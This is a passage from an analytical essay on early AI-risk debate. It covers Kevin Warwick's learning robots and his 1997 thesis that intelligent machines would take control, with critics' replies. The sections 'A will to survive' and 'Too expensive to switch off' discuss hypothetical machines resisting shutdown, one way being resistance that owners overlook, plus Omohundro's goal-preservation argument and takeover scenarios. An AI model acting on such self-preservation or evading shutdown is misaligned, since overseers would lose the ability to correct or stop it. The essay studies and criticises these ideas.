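Most of the current argument doesn't fit his two camps, because it concerns how fast to go and under what conditions. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. This position fits neither camp, because Terrans would oppose superintelligence even under those conditions and Cosmists would not wait for them to be met. The heads of several leading AI companies signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and then went on building. They resemble de Garis more than either camp, except that they generally promise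 benefits to humanity rather than offering to sacrifice it for something greater. The public does not seem to be evenly split, either. In a poll of American adults that the institute published with its statement, nearly two-thirds wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none at all. The most advanced systems also come from companies with enormous data centres, which inspectors could find far more easily than a laboratory in a basement.

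## How did Warwick's robots learn?

Warwick's robots were far simpler than the brain de Garis was trying to build. During the 1990s, Warwick's department built several versions of the "Seven Dwarfs", three-wheeled robots about 15 cm across that learned to move around without bumping into things. The best-documented version stored what it had learned about this task as 45 numbers, so we can follow the learning step by step and check it against the claim that such robots had the brain power of an insect and would soon have that of a cat.

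### The machines and their builders

Warwick presented the robots to the public, but other people did much of the work. According to a Reuters report from November 1996, which a reader copied to the Extropians list, Warwick's colleague David Keating had started the research six years earlier. Ian Kelly, a doctoral student, worked with Keating and others to design the versions that could communicate, and he built them.

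A Dwarf weighed about 600 grams. Each of its two rear wheels had its own motor, so it steered by running the motors differently, and a castor at the front kept it balanced. In *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots*, Warwick, Kelly and colleagues (1995) explain that "completely autonomous" meant that the robot had no cable to a power supply or computer and that nobody steered it by radio.

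The robots found obstacles with ultrasonic sonar, which sends out a sound too high for people to hear and times the echo. *Shared experience learning on a pair of autonomous mobile robots* (Kelly and Keating, 1996) describes a version with three sets of sonar sensors, pointing ahead, to the front left and to the front right.

### Forty-five probabilities

The program sorted the sonar readings into five circumstances: no object near, a distant object on the left or right, and a close object on the left or right. Each of the robot's two motors could run forwards, run backwards or stop, which gave nine possible actions. For each circumstance, the program stored the probability of choosing each action, making 45 probabilities in all.

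Kelly and Keating call these sets of probabilities "fuzzy automata". In engineering, "fuzzy" means that something can belong partly to two categories, so an object at a medium distance can count as partly near and partly far.

The program chose each action at random, giving more weight to actions with higher probabilities. The robot carried out the action for a short time and then checked the result against two rules. Going forward was good when nothing was in range, and getting further away was good when an object was fairly near. A success raised the action's probability for that circumstance, and a failure lowered it.

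Kelly and Keating don't give their formula in the paper's summary, but a standard one shows how this works. Suppose an object is close on the robot's left and all nine actions are equally likely, at 1/9 or 0.111. The wheel lands on "left motor forwards, right motor backwards", which turns the robot to the right. The echoes show that the object is now further away, so the action has succeeded. The program moves that action's probability a tenth of the way towards 1, giving 0.111 + 0.1 × 0.889 = 0.200, and cuts each of the others by a tenth, to 0.100.

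The next time the robot meets a nearby object on its left, the wheel picks "both forwards" and the robot gets closer to it. The program cuts that action's probability by a tenth, to 0.090, and divides the removed 0.010 among the other eight actions.

| Action with an object near on the left | At the start | After the success | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
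| Both forwards | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

The success taught the robot much more than the failure did, because a success identifies an action that works, while a failure rules out only one of nine actions. This may be why Kelly found in his 1997 doctoral thesis, *The Development of Shared Experience Learning in a Group of Mobile Robots*, that robots learned much better from reward alone than from punishment alone, and best with both.

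At this rate, and ignoring failures, the robot would need 21 successful right turns to make that action more than 90% likely. If each success moved the probability three-tenths of the way towards 1, seven successes would be enough. But sonar is noisy, and at the faster rate one false echo could raise the probability of a bad action from 0.111 to 0.378, so a robot learning by itself has to learn fairly slowly.

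### What the engineers supplied

The two rules didn't tell the robot how to move. Nobody programmed it to turn right when there was something on the left, for example, so to that extent it did learn. But the engineers had chosen the circumstances, the actions and the standard of success. A robot that settled on one action for each circumstance could end up with only one of 9^5, or 59,049, strategies, and an engineer could have written a good one by hand in a few minutes.

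Critics also called the engineers' fixed set of automata arbitrary, according to *Dynamic automata for mobile robot learning* (Ashdown and Mitchell, 2005), which proposes a set that can change.

Some of the Reading robots had neural networks for brains, as popular accounts often say of the Dwarfs. *Neural network control of a simple mobile robot* (Mitchell and Keating, 1998) describes networks that processed the sensor readings and developed the strategy for controlling the robot. But in their experiments on sharing experience, Kelly and Keating used a table of probabilities, which is not a neural network because it has no connected units.

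The table is also easy to read. An engineer can print its 45 numbers to see why a Dwarf keeps turning left, which nobody could usefully do with one of de Garis's modules. Warwick nevertheless emphasised the robots' unpredictability. Tech Monitor, drawing on the *Daily Telegraph*, reports that he told the British Association that each of the seven had its own character and that "you can't predict what they're going to do next". That may well be true, but unpredictability doesn't require much intelligence. A robot that picks its actions with a roulette wheel will surprise people, and two identical robots will form different habits if chance gives them different early successes.

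Some of the behaviour visitors saw may not have been learned. Tech Monitor also describes the robots running away from people and travelling in single file like ducks. *Museum Robots*, Hutt and Warwick's account of three exhibits with later robots of similar design, reports that engineers programmed both kinds of behaviour by hand for two of the exhibits. To make the robots queue, for example, they set robot C to follow robot B and robot B to follow robot A, which a visitor steered with a joystick.

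The six robots in the third exhibit did learn. They began with random actions and, by trial and error, learned in about two minutes to follow one another in a line. Visitors who saw only the finished queues could not have told which robots had learned.

Kelly's work on flocking shows how much such group behaviour could depend on the design. Without a leader or a destination, his robots clumped together, because nothing made them go anywhere. They moved as a flock once he added a rule that let leadership pass from one robot to another.

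### One robot teaches another

Kelly and Keating fitted two robots with radios so that one could learn from the other's experience. After each action, the first robot sent the circumstance it had been in, the action it had chosen and how well the action had worked. The second robot then updated its probabilities as if it had tried the action itself. In the example above, it would receive "object near on the left, turn right, success" and raise its probability for that turn from 0.111 to 0.200.

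The message is useful only because both robots use the same list of circumstances and actions, and because turning right has the same effect on both. The engineers in these experiments had fixed in advance what a message could contain, although the publisher's description of the 2004 edition of Warwick's *March of the Machines* says that his robots "communicate in their own language".

Kelly and Keating found that sharing experiences made learning faster and more robust, and allowed the higher learning rates that noise ruled out for a robot on its own. This was presumably because a second robot's experience soon corrected the effect of a false echo. Kelly, Keating and Warwick (1997), in *Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots*, confirmed that a robot receiving another's experiences learned more quickly than one that did not. Kelly and Keating (1998), in *Increased learning rates through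 the sharing of experiences*, tried groups of two and four, and found that learning became faster and more repeatable as they added robots.

The transatlantic lesson between Happy and Bashful took place on Friday 15 November 1996. Each robot sent radio signals to a personal computer in its laboratory, and the computers passed them across the Atlantic over the internet, which was Keating's idea. Goldbaum reports in *Robot Teachers* that Happy, in Buffalo, stood still while it received information from Bashful in Reading. It then moved erratically for a while, but soon it was gliding around a cardboard pen without hitting the walls. Each robot lost anything it had learned from the other when it was switched off.

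Neither Goldbaum nor Reuters specifies what data crossed the Atlantic. Bashful may have sent a series of experiences in the three-part form that Kelly and Keating describe, or its finished table of probabilities. Either would explain why Happy stood still at first. Happy's erratic start suggests that it still had something to learn, and Reuters adds that it went on to learn by trial and error. That makes it hard to tell how much the lesson contributed to Happy's final performance, especially as neither report mentions a comparison with a robot that had received no lesson. The transatlantic test showed that the link worked, but the evidence that sharing helps comes from the laboratory experiments.

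Later in the demonstration, Happy began to bump into the wall, either because the floor was slippery or because dust had built up on its wheels. When it then slowed down, the organisers thought it was adapting, as a baby does when learning to walk. They may have been right, but without a record of its probabilities before and after, it is hard to rule out that the dust slowed it down. Few people would think to simulate dusty wheels, so the incident does support one argument for the Reading approach. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the revised edition of Warwick's book, argues that building real robots can teach researchers things that simulations miss, because it is easy to assume unrealistically uniform conditions in a simulation.

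Warwick told reporters that day that this was "a major breakthrough for machinekind" and the first time a robot had programmed another. The claim overstated its novelty, since Kelly and Keating published their work with the radio-linked pair in the same year. He was more modest in Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999), where he called it "a fairly simple demonstration that robots do learn and adapt" and said with a laugh that he had no idea why it was in the *Guinness Book of Records*.

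### As clever as a wasp?

The bookseller's description of Warwick's *March of the Machines*, first published in 1997, says he has robots with "the brain power of a wasp" and that robots with the brain power of a cat will follow soon. Another description of the same edition puts the cat-level robots five years away. The wording may be the publisher's, but the Reading group had already called one of its own machines a "simple robot insect" in the title of a 1994 paper.

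Neither description specifies what was being counted. If it was neurons, the comparison fails, because the Dwarfs in the teaching experiments had 45 probabilities and no neurons, while a honeybee, a close relative of the wasps, has about a million. A cat has roughly a billion, about a thousand times as many as a honeybee.

Even an equal number of neurons would not give equal ability. Some parasitic wasps are about 0.2 mm long and have around 7,400 neurons, yet they can fly and find the insect eggs in which they lay their own. Seven full modules of de Garis's CAM-Brain Machine would have contained 8,064 artificial neurons, and nobody had found a way to make seven modules do anything comparable. The connections between an insect's neurons evolved over hundreds of millions of years. A real neuron is also much more complicated than a unit that adds up pulses, and a wasp's brain works with a body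 and senses that suit it.

The comparison makes more sense if it refers to behaviour. The Dwarfs avoided obstacles, moved in groups and found their way to a charger when their batteries ran low, and many insects do similar things. But a wasp also flies, hunts, builds a nest and finds its way back to it. Ranking machines by a single skill can give almost any result. The best computer of 1997 would have ranked above every animal at chess but below every wasp at nest-building. Winfield (2017), in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, argues that intelligence is not one thing that animals or robots have more or less of, and that no satisfactory definition covers all animals as well as robots.

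Warwick came to much the same view. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a review of his book *QI*, quotes him describing intelligence as "a complex multi-dimensional facility" rather than a single number. This description is hard to reconcile with a single scale running from wasp to cat to human. According to Andrew, Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate in the earlier book, though not consistently. Andrew also reports that Warwick was encouraged that people found the Reading robots life-like. But people are easily impressed in this way, and a robot that runs away when they approach will seem alive to them whether it learned to do so or an engineer programmed it.

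Andrew notes that Warwick acknowledged an enormous gap between the Dwarfs and the machines he feared. The Dwarfs were also far less capable than insects. A much later article, *Robots with insect brains*, still calls it "an engineer's dream" to build a robot that can move, navigate and survive in complex conditions as competently as an insect.

Students at Reading built a robot cat called Hissing Sid as a project. It walked on legs driven by compressed air, and the hiss gave it its name. Warwick took it on a lecture tour of Russia, and it became best known when British Airways refused it a seat because the airline did not allow animals in the cabin. Hissing Sid is known mainly from press and popular accounts like these, which give no information about whether it could learn.

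## Why did Warwick expect machines to take control?

Warwick argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent creatures on it, so more intelligent machines will dominate humans. He made this case in *March of the Machines*, published on 6 March 1997, and in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* the next day. He was worried about these future machines, and never claimed that robots like the Dwarfs could take over.

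Warwick gave two reasons why people would be unable to switch such machines off. The article gives only the first, that people will have come to depend on them, which doesn't require any machine to be hostile. The book adds that some machines will act to keep themselves running, which would set them against anyone trying to stop them.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Many animals are stronger or faster than humans, so Warwick concluded in the article that intelligence put humans in first place and keeps them there. He accepted that machines might never be conscious or think as people do, but saw no reason this should stop them from being more intelligent. He expected their differences from people to help them. Salon quotes him in 1999 listing their speed, memory and logic, as well as their ability to sense things people can't, such as infrared and ultrasound.

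Warwick was sensible to leave consciousness out of his argument. A chess program can win without enjoying the game, so proving that machines cannot feel would not show that they are unable to run an army.

The claim that intelligence brings dominance is weaker, and one of Warwick's own examples counts against it. He imagines the birth of a superhuman with 1,000 times normal brain power, and says that people could drop it in the Thames one night and sleep soundly. If so, even an enormous advantage in intelligence does little for a being alone among people who control everything it needs. Warwick allows for this when he says that a network with no way to affect the physical world could only take over banking, the stock exchange and trade. But that would still give it a lot of power, because whoever controls the banks can pay people to do the physical work.

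Don Braben complained in *New Scientist* in May 1997 that Warwick never clearly said what intelligence was, although his whole thesis depended on it. Andrew thought that Warwick's usual equation of intelligence with dominance had a "flavour of tautology". If intelligence means the power to dominate, more intelligent machines will dominate by definition, but a fast processor or a large memory is then no evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent. If it means skill at tasks such as calculation and chess, machines may well surpass people, but it doesn't follow that machines will rule people.

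Warwick's broader view of intelligence in *QI* partly answers Braben. Times Higher Education describes a "hypersphere" test that people could adapt to their own idea of which abilities matter. This clarifies the concept but makes the argument harder to complete, because Warwick would have to say which abilities bring power and show that machines will surpass people in those. Instead, he kept his earlier conclusion, writing that humans had lived by the sword of intelligence and would die by it "in the hands of robots".

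Andrew (2001), in *Robo Sapiens*, a review of a book about robot builders, gave another reason to question the premise. If the scientist James Lovelock was right that living things together keep the Earth habitable, human survival depends partly on algae and microbes, which greatly influence human life but have no intelligence in Warwick's sense.

### Why people would hand over decisions

Warwick expected people to give machines the military power they would need to take control. He describes a defence system that responds to an attack by launching missiles or pilotless fighters without waiting for a human order. If the system is intelligent, it may decide to fire first, especially if the enemy has a similar one. The side with the more intelligent system wins, and humans become pawns in a chess game between machines.

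In the book, he expected arms races to put constant pressure on armies to give their robots more autonomy, and economic competition to do the same for automation in general. He gives no formal model, but a standard one from game theory shows why two countries might both make a choice that neither likes. Suppose that each country either keeps a human check on its weapons or lets a machine decide, and scores the result from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first number in each cell is country A's score:

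| | B keeps the human check | B lets the machine decide |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the human check | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A lets the machine decide | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by letting the machine decide. The same is true for B, so both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This changes if both governments think that an automatic system is likely to start a war by mistake. The score for automating alone then falls from 4 to below 3, and neither has a reason to automate first.

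Some evidence already supported this part of the argument. Since 1980, the US Navy has had guns that can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without a human order, because a sailor might decide too slowly. Andrew reports that Warwick counted stock-trading computer networks among his dangerous machines, since they pursue goals too fast for people to check each step. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The loss involved no intent to harm, and the firm had given the software control because a slower trader would have lost business.

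### Too expensive to switch off

Warwick expected readers to object that people can always turn a machine off. He replied that turning off military machines would leave a country open to attack. He also said that switching off the Internet was impossible because it was too big and people depended on it too much.

The more people depend on a system, the more risk they have reason to accept before switching it off, even if the system becomes no more cunning or hostile. As a rough example, suppose that switching it off would cost $1 trillion, and that leaving it on risks a disaster costing $50 trillion. Counting only money, switching it off makes sense if the chance of disaster is above 1/50, or 2%. If people come to rely on the system twice as heavily, switching it off costs $2 trillion and the threshold rises to 4%.

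"Impossible" was too strong, though. In early 2011, the Egyptian government cut off nearly all Internet access in the country for about five days, which the OECD estimated cost $90 million. Nobody can shut down the whole world's Internet at once, but a government that is frightened enough can shut down its own part and accept the loss.

John Durant, who reviewed the book in the *New Statesman* in April 1997, thought Warwick had the relationship between people and machines backwards. He saw computers as expressions of human power and wrote that "we use the machines; they don't use us". This is a good reply to the idea that present-day computers are our future masters, but it doesn't answer the argument from dependence. People can be unable to give up something they use, just as a town can't drain the reservoir that supplies all its water.

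Dependence alone doesn't lead to Warwick's conclusion, either. People depend on the electricity grid without being enslaved. Near the end of the article, he moves from losing control of the Internet to "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets, only by assuming again that the most intelligent party rules.

Andrew had a more modest fear, that people might come to rely on machines that seemed reliable and then run into an unforeseen bug. His main example was the "millennium bug". Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might misread 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and there were few serious failures when the date came. They could not switch their computers off, but they could fix them, and they knew exactly when the fault would appear, which is rare.

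In the interview with Abram, Warwick describes a machine that failed without rebelling, although he uses the example for a different purpose. His students built Roger, a wheeled robot, to run a half marathon by following two metres behind an infrared transmitter on Warwick's back. During the race, Roger detected the sun, headed towards it instead, and crashed at the side of the road. Warwick commented that Roger had been trying to do what its makers wanted but saw the world differently. A similar mistake in a missile system could kill a great many people without the system rebelling.

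### A will to survive

In the book, Warwick argued that machines that could modify themselves might develop a will to survive, and that these machines would be more likely to resist being switched off. De Garis worried about similar self-modification. According to Andrew, Warwick also thought that builders might deliberately give machines the goal of surviving, particularly autonomous weapons such as cruise missiles, which have to survive long enough to reach a target.

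Selection could make resistance to shutdown common among machines even if it were rare at first. Suppose 10 of 1,000 machines resist shutdown, and each year their owners manage to switch off half of the ordinary machines but only a tenth of the resisters. After ten years, about one ordinary machine and three or four resisters are left. This example assumes that owners ignore behaviour when choosing which machines to switch off, and that they never replace any. Real owners would get rid of troublesome machines first and buy more copies of obedient ones, so selection would work against any resistance they noticed. To survive, a machine would have to resist in ways that people overlooked, or be so useful that they put up with it.

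Stephen Omohundro's later argument about machines that protect their goals gives Warwick's claim better support, because it doesn't depend on selection. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off if it understands that it can't reach the goal afterwards. It can have this reason without fear, ambition or a separate survival instinct. However, it must be able to plan and know what a switch is for, and none of the Reading robots met those requirements.

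Durant's charge of anthropomorphism applies to this part of the book. In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Warwick suggested that the computer had "let Kasparov win" after showing him who was the better player. Deep Blue compared enormous numbers of positions and chose the move that scored best, and it had no means of deciding to lose. Durant found a good deal of anthropomorphism in the book and could not tell how seriously Warwick meant it. The anthropomorphism doesn't refute the survival argument, since a missile can dodge an interceptor without feeling afraid, but it does make Warwick a less reliable judge of what machines are likely to want.

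His picture of life under machine rule has the same problem. Jim Fehlinger copied part of the chapter "In the Year 2050" to the Extropians list in October 1999. In that excerpt, machines castrate human labourers and trim their brains to remove anger and abstract thought. The labourers work almost 16 hours a day from the age of 12, and most are worn out and sent to the incinerator at 27 or 28. A few wild humans hide underground from poison gas. Andrew adds that Warwick imagined machines hunting people for sport.

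A will to survive would explain why machines stopped people from switching them off, but not why they would farm people. The labourers' main advantage is that they can climb over rough ground, yet Warwick's publisher promised robots with better practical skills than humans. Such robots would have little reason to feed each labourer for 12 years in return for about 15 years of work. Finney objected on the list that people had been responsible for every real case of this kind of treatment, in labour camps and concentration camps. He saw no reason to expect machines to be worse, and thought it just as likely that people would enslave intelligent machines.

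### Could loyal machines defeat the rebels?

In a long discussion of the book in the Russian journal *Human Physiology* in 2000, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva called Warwick's predictions of rebellion "grossly exaggerated". They described machines as man-made human organs that extend what people can do. They argued that people would program intelligent machines to share human aims, and that if a few still went wrong, society would use other machines to help deal with them, much as it deals with dangerous people.

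Andrew had made a similar point about Warwick's comparison of the brain, which can hardly grow, with machine networks, which can expand indefinitely. He thought Warwick should have compared a group of machines that had escaped human control with people working alongside all the machines that still served them. That comparison made a takeover look less likely.

This is a strong objection to the idea of a single rebel machine. If one machine in ten breaks away and the machines are equally capable, the loyal ones outnumber the rebels nine to one. But the objection assumes that machines go wrong separately. Dangerous people have individual histories, whereas a million machines may run the same program, so a fault that turns one against humans may turn them all. People would also have to let the loyal machines fight at machine speed, which would mean handing over the kind of military decision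 that Warwick had warned about.

Warwick is not known to have answered Medvedev and Aldasheva. The closest he came was in the Salon interview, where he responded to computer scientists who believed that people can always determine what machines will do because people program them. He called this "a complete load of rubbish", because robots that learn do things their programmers never chose. He was right about learning robots, but their unpredictability does not show that they would act together against people.

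### The forecasts and their dates

Warwick and his publisher gave dates for some of the predictions. Besides the cat-level robots, the blurb of the 1997 edition included a prediction that robots would be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty years. The publisher made a bolder claim in a description of the same edition, writing that robots "could be as intelligent as humans" in ten years.

| Forecast | Where it appeared | Due | Position in 2026 |
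|---|---|---|---|
| Robots with the brain power of a cat | Blurb, 1997 | 2002 | Wrong. Four-legged robots now run and climb stairs, but none is known to hunt, jump and look after itself as a cat does |
| Robots possibly as intelligent as humans | Publisher's description, 1997 | 2007 | Wrong |
| Robots more intelligent than humans | Blurb, 1997 | 2007 to 2047 | Still open |
| Computers with roughly the power of a human brain | Salon, 1999 | 2019 to 2029 | Right for processing speed on common estimates, disputed for general ability |
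| Machines dominant over humans | Book | 2050 | Not yet due |

The short-range forecasts failed completely, and the publisher seems to have softened them quickly. The World of Books description of the 1998 revised edition still mentions robots with the brain power of a wasp, but it drops the references to a cat and to ten years. It says only that robots "may" be more intelligent than humans in some ways.

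Warwick's longer-term forecasts look better. When he spoke to Salon, many people would have thought it absurd that computers might rival human brains by 2029. As of 2026, AI systems outperform most people at many tasks in mathematics, programming and writing. Whether any of them is more intelligent than a human overall depends on the definition that Braben asked for in 1997.

The most capable systems are also programs in data centres, whereas the book's original subtitle promised a "new race of robots". In May 2026, HírTv's *Megszületett a robotok „agya”* reported on a London company whose humanoid robots were still prototypes. The company claimed its two-legged model had learned to walk in 48 hours by practising in a simulation that ran a thousand times faster than real time, and it hoped for mass production in 2027. The Dwarfs had also learned to move by trial and error, so Warwick was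 right to expect learned movement to matter. But the company had yet to show that its robots could work in ordinary workplaces.

### A treaty against proliferation

The article offers no remedy and says "bankruptcy is the only conclusion". The publisher's description of the book says Warwick saw an urgent need for an "anti-proliferation treaty". The short descriptions do not explain what such a treaty would forbid, who would inspect for violations, or whether it would have allowed the Reading robots.

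A treaty does address one cause that Warwick identified. In the table of two countries above, each is safer if both keep a human check, but it is too dangerous for either to keep one alone. A treaty with reliable inspections would let both keep the check and get 3 instead of 2. Inspection is difficult because somebody can copy a program in seconds, whereas nuclear inspectors can look for uranium, plutonium and the large plants that process them. The treaty would also have to distinguish a dangerously intelligent machine from a useful one, which again requires a definition of intelligence.

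Similar proposals have returned, including the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues in a commentary published by the defence institute RUSI that all governments should be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. That is true of a machine everyone knows is uncontrollable, but Warwick's arms race is harder to stop because each government sees only a slightly better weapon that it expects to control, and fears its rival will get it first.

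### Joining the machines

Warwick's second remedy was to connect human brains to machines, so that people would share in any advance in machine intelligence. This may not have been his original reason for having an implant. In the Abram interview, he traces the idea of the implant to laboratory conversations in 1996 and 1997 about a small chip for identifying computers, and to the question of whether it would work inside a person. By October 1999, however, he was telling Salon that he was working on implants "with a view to maybe save the world". In 2001, Andrew noticed that Warwick had changed his position somewhat and now expected human-robot hybrids to replace people as they are.

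In August 1998, Warwick's family doctor, George Boulos, put a glass capsule about 2.5 cm long into Warwick's left arm. It held chips that identified him by radio, and for nine days the computers in his building opened doors, turned on lights and greeted him by name. The implant did nothing to address the threat of superhuman machines. Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, pointed out that a badge on Warwick's shirt would have done the same job.

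The second implant was more ambitious. In 2002, surgeons fired a plate of 100 tiny electrodes into a nerve in his arm and ran wires under the skin to electronics in a gauntlet. The system could read signals from the nerve and send pulses back into it. Warwick used it in several ways:

- Wearing a blindfold, he sensed nearby objects through an ultrasonic detector, which sent more pulses as an object came closer.
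- At Columbia University in New York, he moved his hand, and the nerve signals travelled over the Internet to a robot hand in Reading. As the robot hand gripped an object, sensors in its fingertips sent pulses back, faster when the grip was tighter.
- On 10 June 2002, Boulos put two electrodes into a nerve of Warwick's wife, Irena. Each time she closed her hand, Warwick received a pulse.

These experiments showed that a healthy person could learn to use a new sense and control a distant machine through a nerve. They did not make Warwick more intelligent, and he never claimed that they had. Times Higher Education reported that he had hoped to experience Irena's emotions, but the link he describes to Abram worked like a telegraph, sending him a pulse each time she closed her hand. If she had closed it three times a second, with each pulse carrying one bit, she could have sent him three bits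 a second. Linguists estimate that ordinary speech carries about 39 bits a second.

A connection to the brain might one day carry far more, but it would still face a problem that follows from Warwick's own argument. He expected competition to reward the fastest and most intelligent decision-maker. If the machine half of a joined mind does most of the thinking, the human half slows it down, and a rival with no human half will beat it. Warwick seems to have accepted this about driving. He wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics* (2016) that people were unlikely to steer cars with a skullcap of electrodes, and that fully autonomous vehicles were "much more likely".

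The remedy would also increase dependence on machines. People already find it hard to switch off a network that runs their banks, and would find it harder if the network were part of their own minds. Warwick also suggested to Abram that a soldier could stay at home and have a tank as part of his body, which would be unlikely to slow an arms race.

It is also unclear who would be saved. Warwick told Salon that a person linked to a computer becomes something different and that "your values and judgment will change". He offered this as an attraction, but it means upgraded people might not care much about everyone else. People who refused an implant or could not afford one would face superhuman cyborgs as well as superhuman machines. Joining machines might help some people keep up for a while, but it doesn't address the danger to humanity that Warwick described.

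The idea of merging humans with machines still has influential supporters. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", according to an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). The article also reports a TED 2026 talk in which D. Scott Phoenix predicted that people would accept brain chips because a colleague would get one first. Phoenix was making Warwick's argument about competition, but as a reason to welcome the result.

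Durant had asked why Warwick continued his research if he believed his own thesis. Warwick's best answer was the implants, which he saw as part of a "race against time", but they don't explain why he kept building learning robots. Salon observed that Warwick called it "crazy and stupid" to give machines power over how the world operates, and that he then explained his experiments with the Dwarfs. He could fairly have replied that a 600-gram robot in a pen had no such power.

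### His later statements

Warwick kept the warning but became less certain of the outcome. In 2010, Gizmodo's *Watch an Interview With the World’s First Cyborg* quoted him as saying that someday people would switch on a machine and be unable to switch it off. In 2018, according to HotNews' Romanian report *Kevin Warwick, profesorul ”cyborg”*, he was determined to have a brain implant but feared it could cause bleeding or infection or damage how his brain worked. Until then, all his implants had been in his arm.

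Warwick's latest detailed statement found on AI risk is his June 2019 interview with Abram, in which he described two possible futures. In the good one, people link their brains to AI and to each other, communicate by thought and learn to think in hundreds of dimensions. In the bad one, people don't form these links. They have already handed too much over to machines, which make the decisions, and people lose control and then their lives. Warwick conceded that this sounded like science fiction, but when Abram suggested that he was looking many years ahead, he answered that for him it was "tomorrow as it were".

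Warwick didn't think machines had reached human-level intelligence by then. He also told Abram that an intelligent machine makes its own decisions, so people would have to worry about it, and a machine that causes no problems therefore can't be intelligent. This is close to the circular definition that Andrew had criticised twenty years before. As in 1997, Warwick said that people who would simply pull the plug were picturing a computer in the corner of a room. He expected the danger to come from a network, and said nobody could in practice switch off the Internet.

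## How did other scientists and the early AI-risk community respond?

Most people who already took superhuman AI seriously agreed with de Garis that it was dangerous. They disputed his engineering claims and his prediction of war, and some doubted he was sincere. Warwick drew more criticism from fellow scientists, who complained about his publicity as much as his reasoning.

### First notices on the Extropians list

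Most of the reactions to de Garis that can be dated come from the Extropians mailing list. Goertzel, in *The Extropian Creed*, calls the list "hugely active" and names Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil among the movement's better-known figures. The list's members welcomed radical technology, so their replies are a poor guide to what the public or the average AI researcher thought.

Damien Broderick, an Australian science fiction writer, told the list about the billion-neuron plan on 3 November 1996 in a message titled *de Garis brain project*, and said it might be old news (Broderick, 1996). Two months later, Leitl (1997) posted another of de Garis's ambitions, that Japan should employ 2,000 scientists and engineers between 2000 and 2005 to work on a brain of 10 million modules. De Garis had cautioned that nobody had officially announced such a project.

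Eugene Leitl already knew of de Garis well when, on 25 June 1997, he forwarded a notice that de Garis had sent to a list for researchers on genetic algorithms. In the notice, *Maximizing Evolution Speed & CAM-Brain Machine*, de Garis (1997) announced that he and Michael Korkin were about to show a prototype of the CBM at a conference, and that further machines might cost about $70,000 each. Leitl's only comment was "Ah. It's him again." Starlab later agreed to pay half a million dollars, far more than de Garis had estimated.

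Hal Finney then summarized the *Wired* interview on 28 August. He gave no opinion on whether the war would happen, but noted that de Garis was still working on a "milli-brain" of a million neurons and concluded that de Garis seemed to have "a ways to go before his machines take over". A search found no replies, though it could easily have missed one under a different heading.

On 11 December, Broderick (1997), in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, recalled a "flurry" about de Garis on the list a year or so before and checked his website again to see whether he was keeping to his schedule. Broderick copied out what he found without judging it. De Garis wrote that his group already had 10 million neurons and expected to reach a billion by 2001, the same figures he had given at the time of Broderick's 1996 notice. The count had not changed in 13 months, although reaching the target required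 a hundredfold increase. On the website, de Garis now promised a finished CBM by the summer of 1998 and a robot kitten by April 1999, but he met neither date.

No one in these messages from 1996 and 1997 disputed the danger or argued against the war. De Garis had an interesting machine that he had not finished.

### Doubts about the engineering

Discussion of the machine on the list became more critical on 26 January 2000. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain has hundreds of regions, each with its own local structure, an overall plan for how they communicate, and learning processes that draw further structure from the senses. He argued that de Garis would end up with "a big honkin' earthworm" unless he had a way to put as much richness into his network.

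Leitl agreed that size was necessary but not sufficient, and could not make sense of the plan to assemble the blocks by hand. Ramez Naam at first worried that the connections might be random. After reading more of de Garis's website, he learned that a genetic algorithm evolved the modules, but he complained that de Garis did not give the fitness criteria and said almost nothing about how the modules would connect. Naam was still the most hopeful of the three. He thought that a network that large might prove a powerful learning machine, and that hardware able to simulate a trillion neurons by 2011 might make it possible to run a scanned human brain.

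These were good criticisms. The project never solved the problems of wiring the modules together and choosing the scores, which the three men had identified by reading a website. Yudkowsky's other conclusion, that software rather than hardware would decide when superhuman AI arrived, has held up less well. The neural networks that eventually succeeded needed enormous computing power as well as better training methods.

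### Which team to join

The war forecast got its first real discussion in September 1999. In *Artilects & stuff*, den Otter (1999) quoted the forecast, wrote that he "couldn't agree more", and supposed this made him a Terran, "though it sounds a bit Luddite". Spike Jones, another member, asked which side he should join if he thought artilects were extremely dangerous but impossible to stop forever, so responsible people had to build them carefully.

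On 14 September, Yudkowsky, who had just turned 20, answered, "Probably the Grown-Ups Team." He thought AI was even more dangerous than Jones did, but less dangerous than humans, and he placed de Garis in the same "fantasyland" as most futurists.

His reason was strange, and it failed as a criticism because it misread de Garis's forecast. He thought de Garis expected Cosmists and Terrans to settle the matter in a sort of worldwide debate, but den Otter had just quoted de Garis predicting a war that would kill billions. The critic may have been thinking of de Garis's website, where readers could sign up for either team.

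Jones's question was a stronger objection because it described a position de Garis had no name for. A person could fear artilects as much as any Terran, expect somebody to build them anyway, and conclude that the important thing was how they were built. Most of the later AI-risk community held some version of this view.

### "Acting concerned"

De Garis's television appearances shifted the argument to his character. In June 2000 Bryan Moss came across the Discovery Channel film in which de Garis compared himself to Frankenstein. Moss described shots of the Bomb, human skulls and a serious-looking de Garis beside his machine, and called it sensationalism. He also found it disturbing to compare intelligence with explosives.

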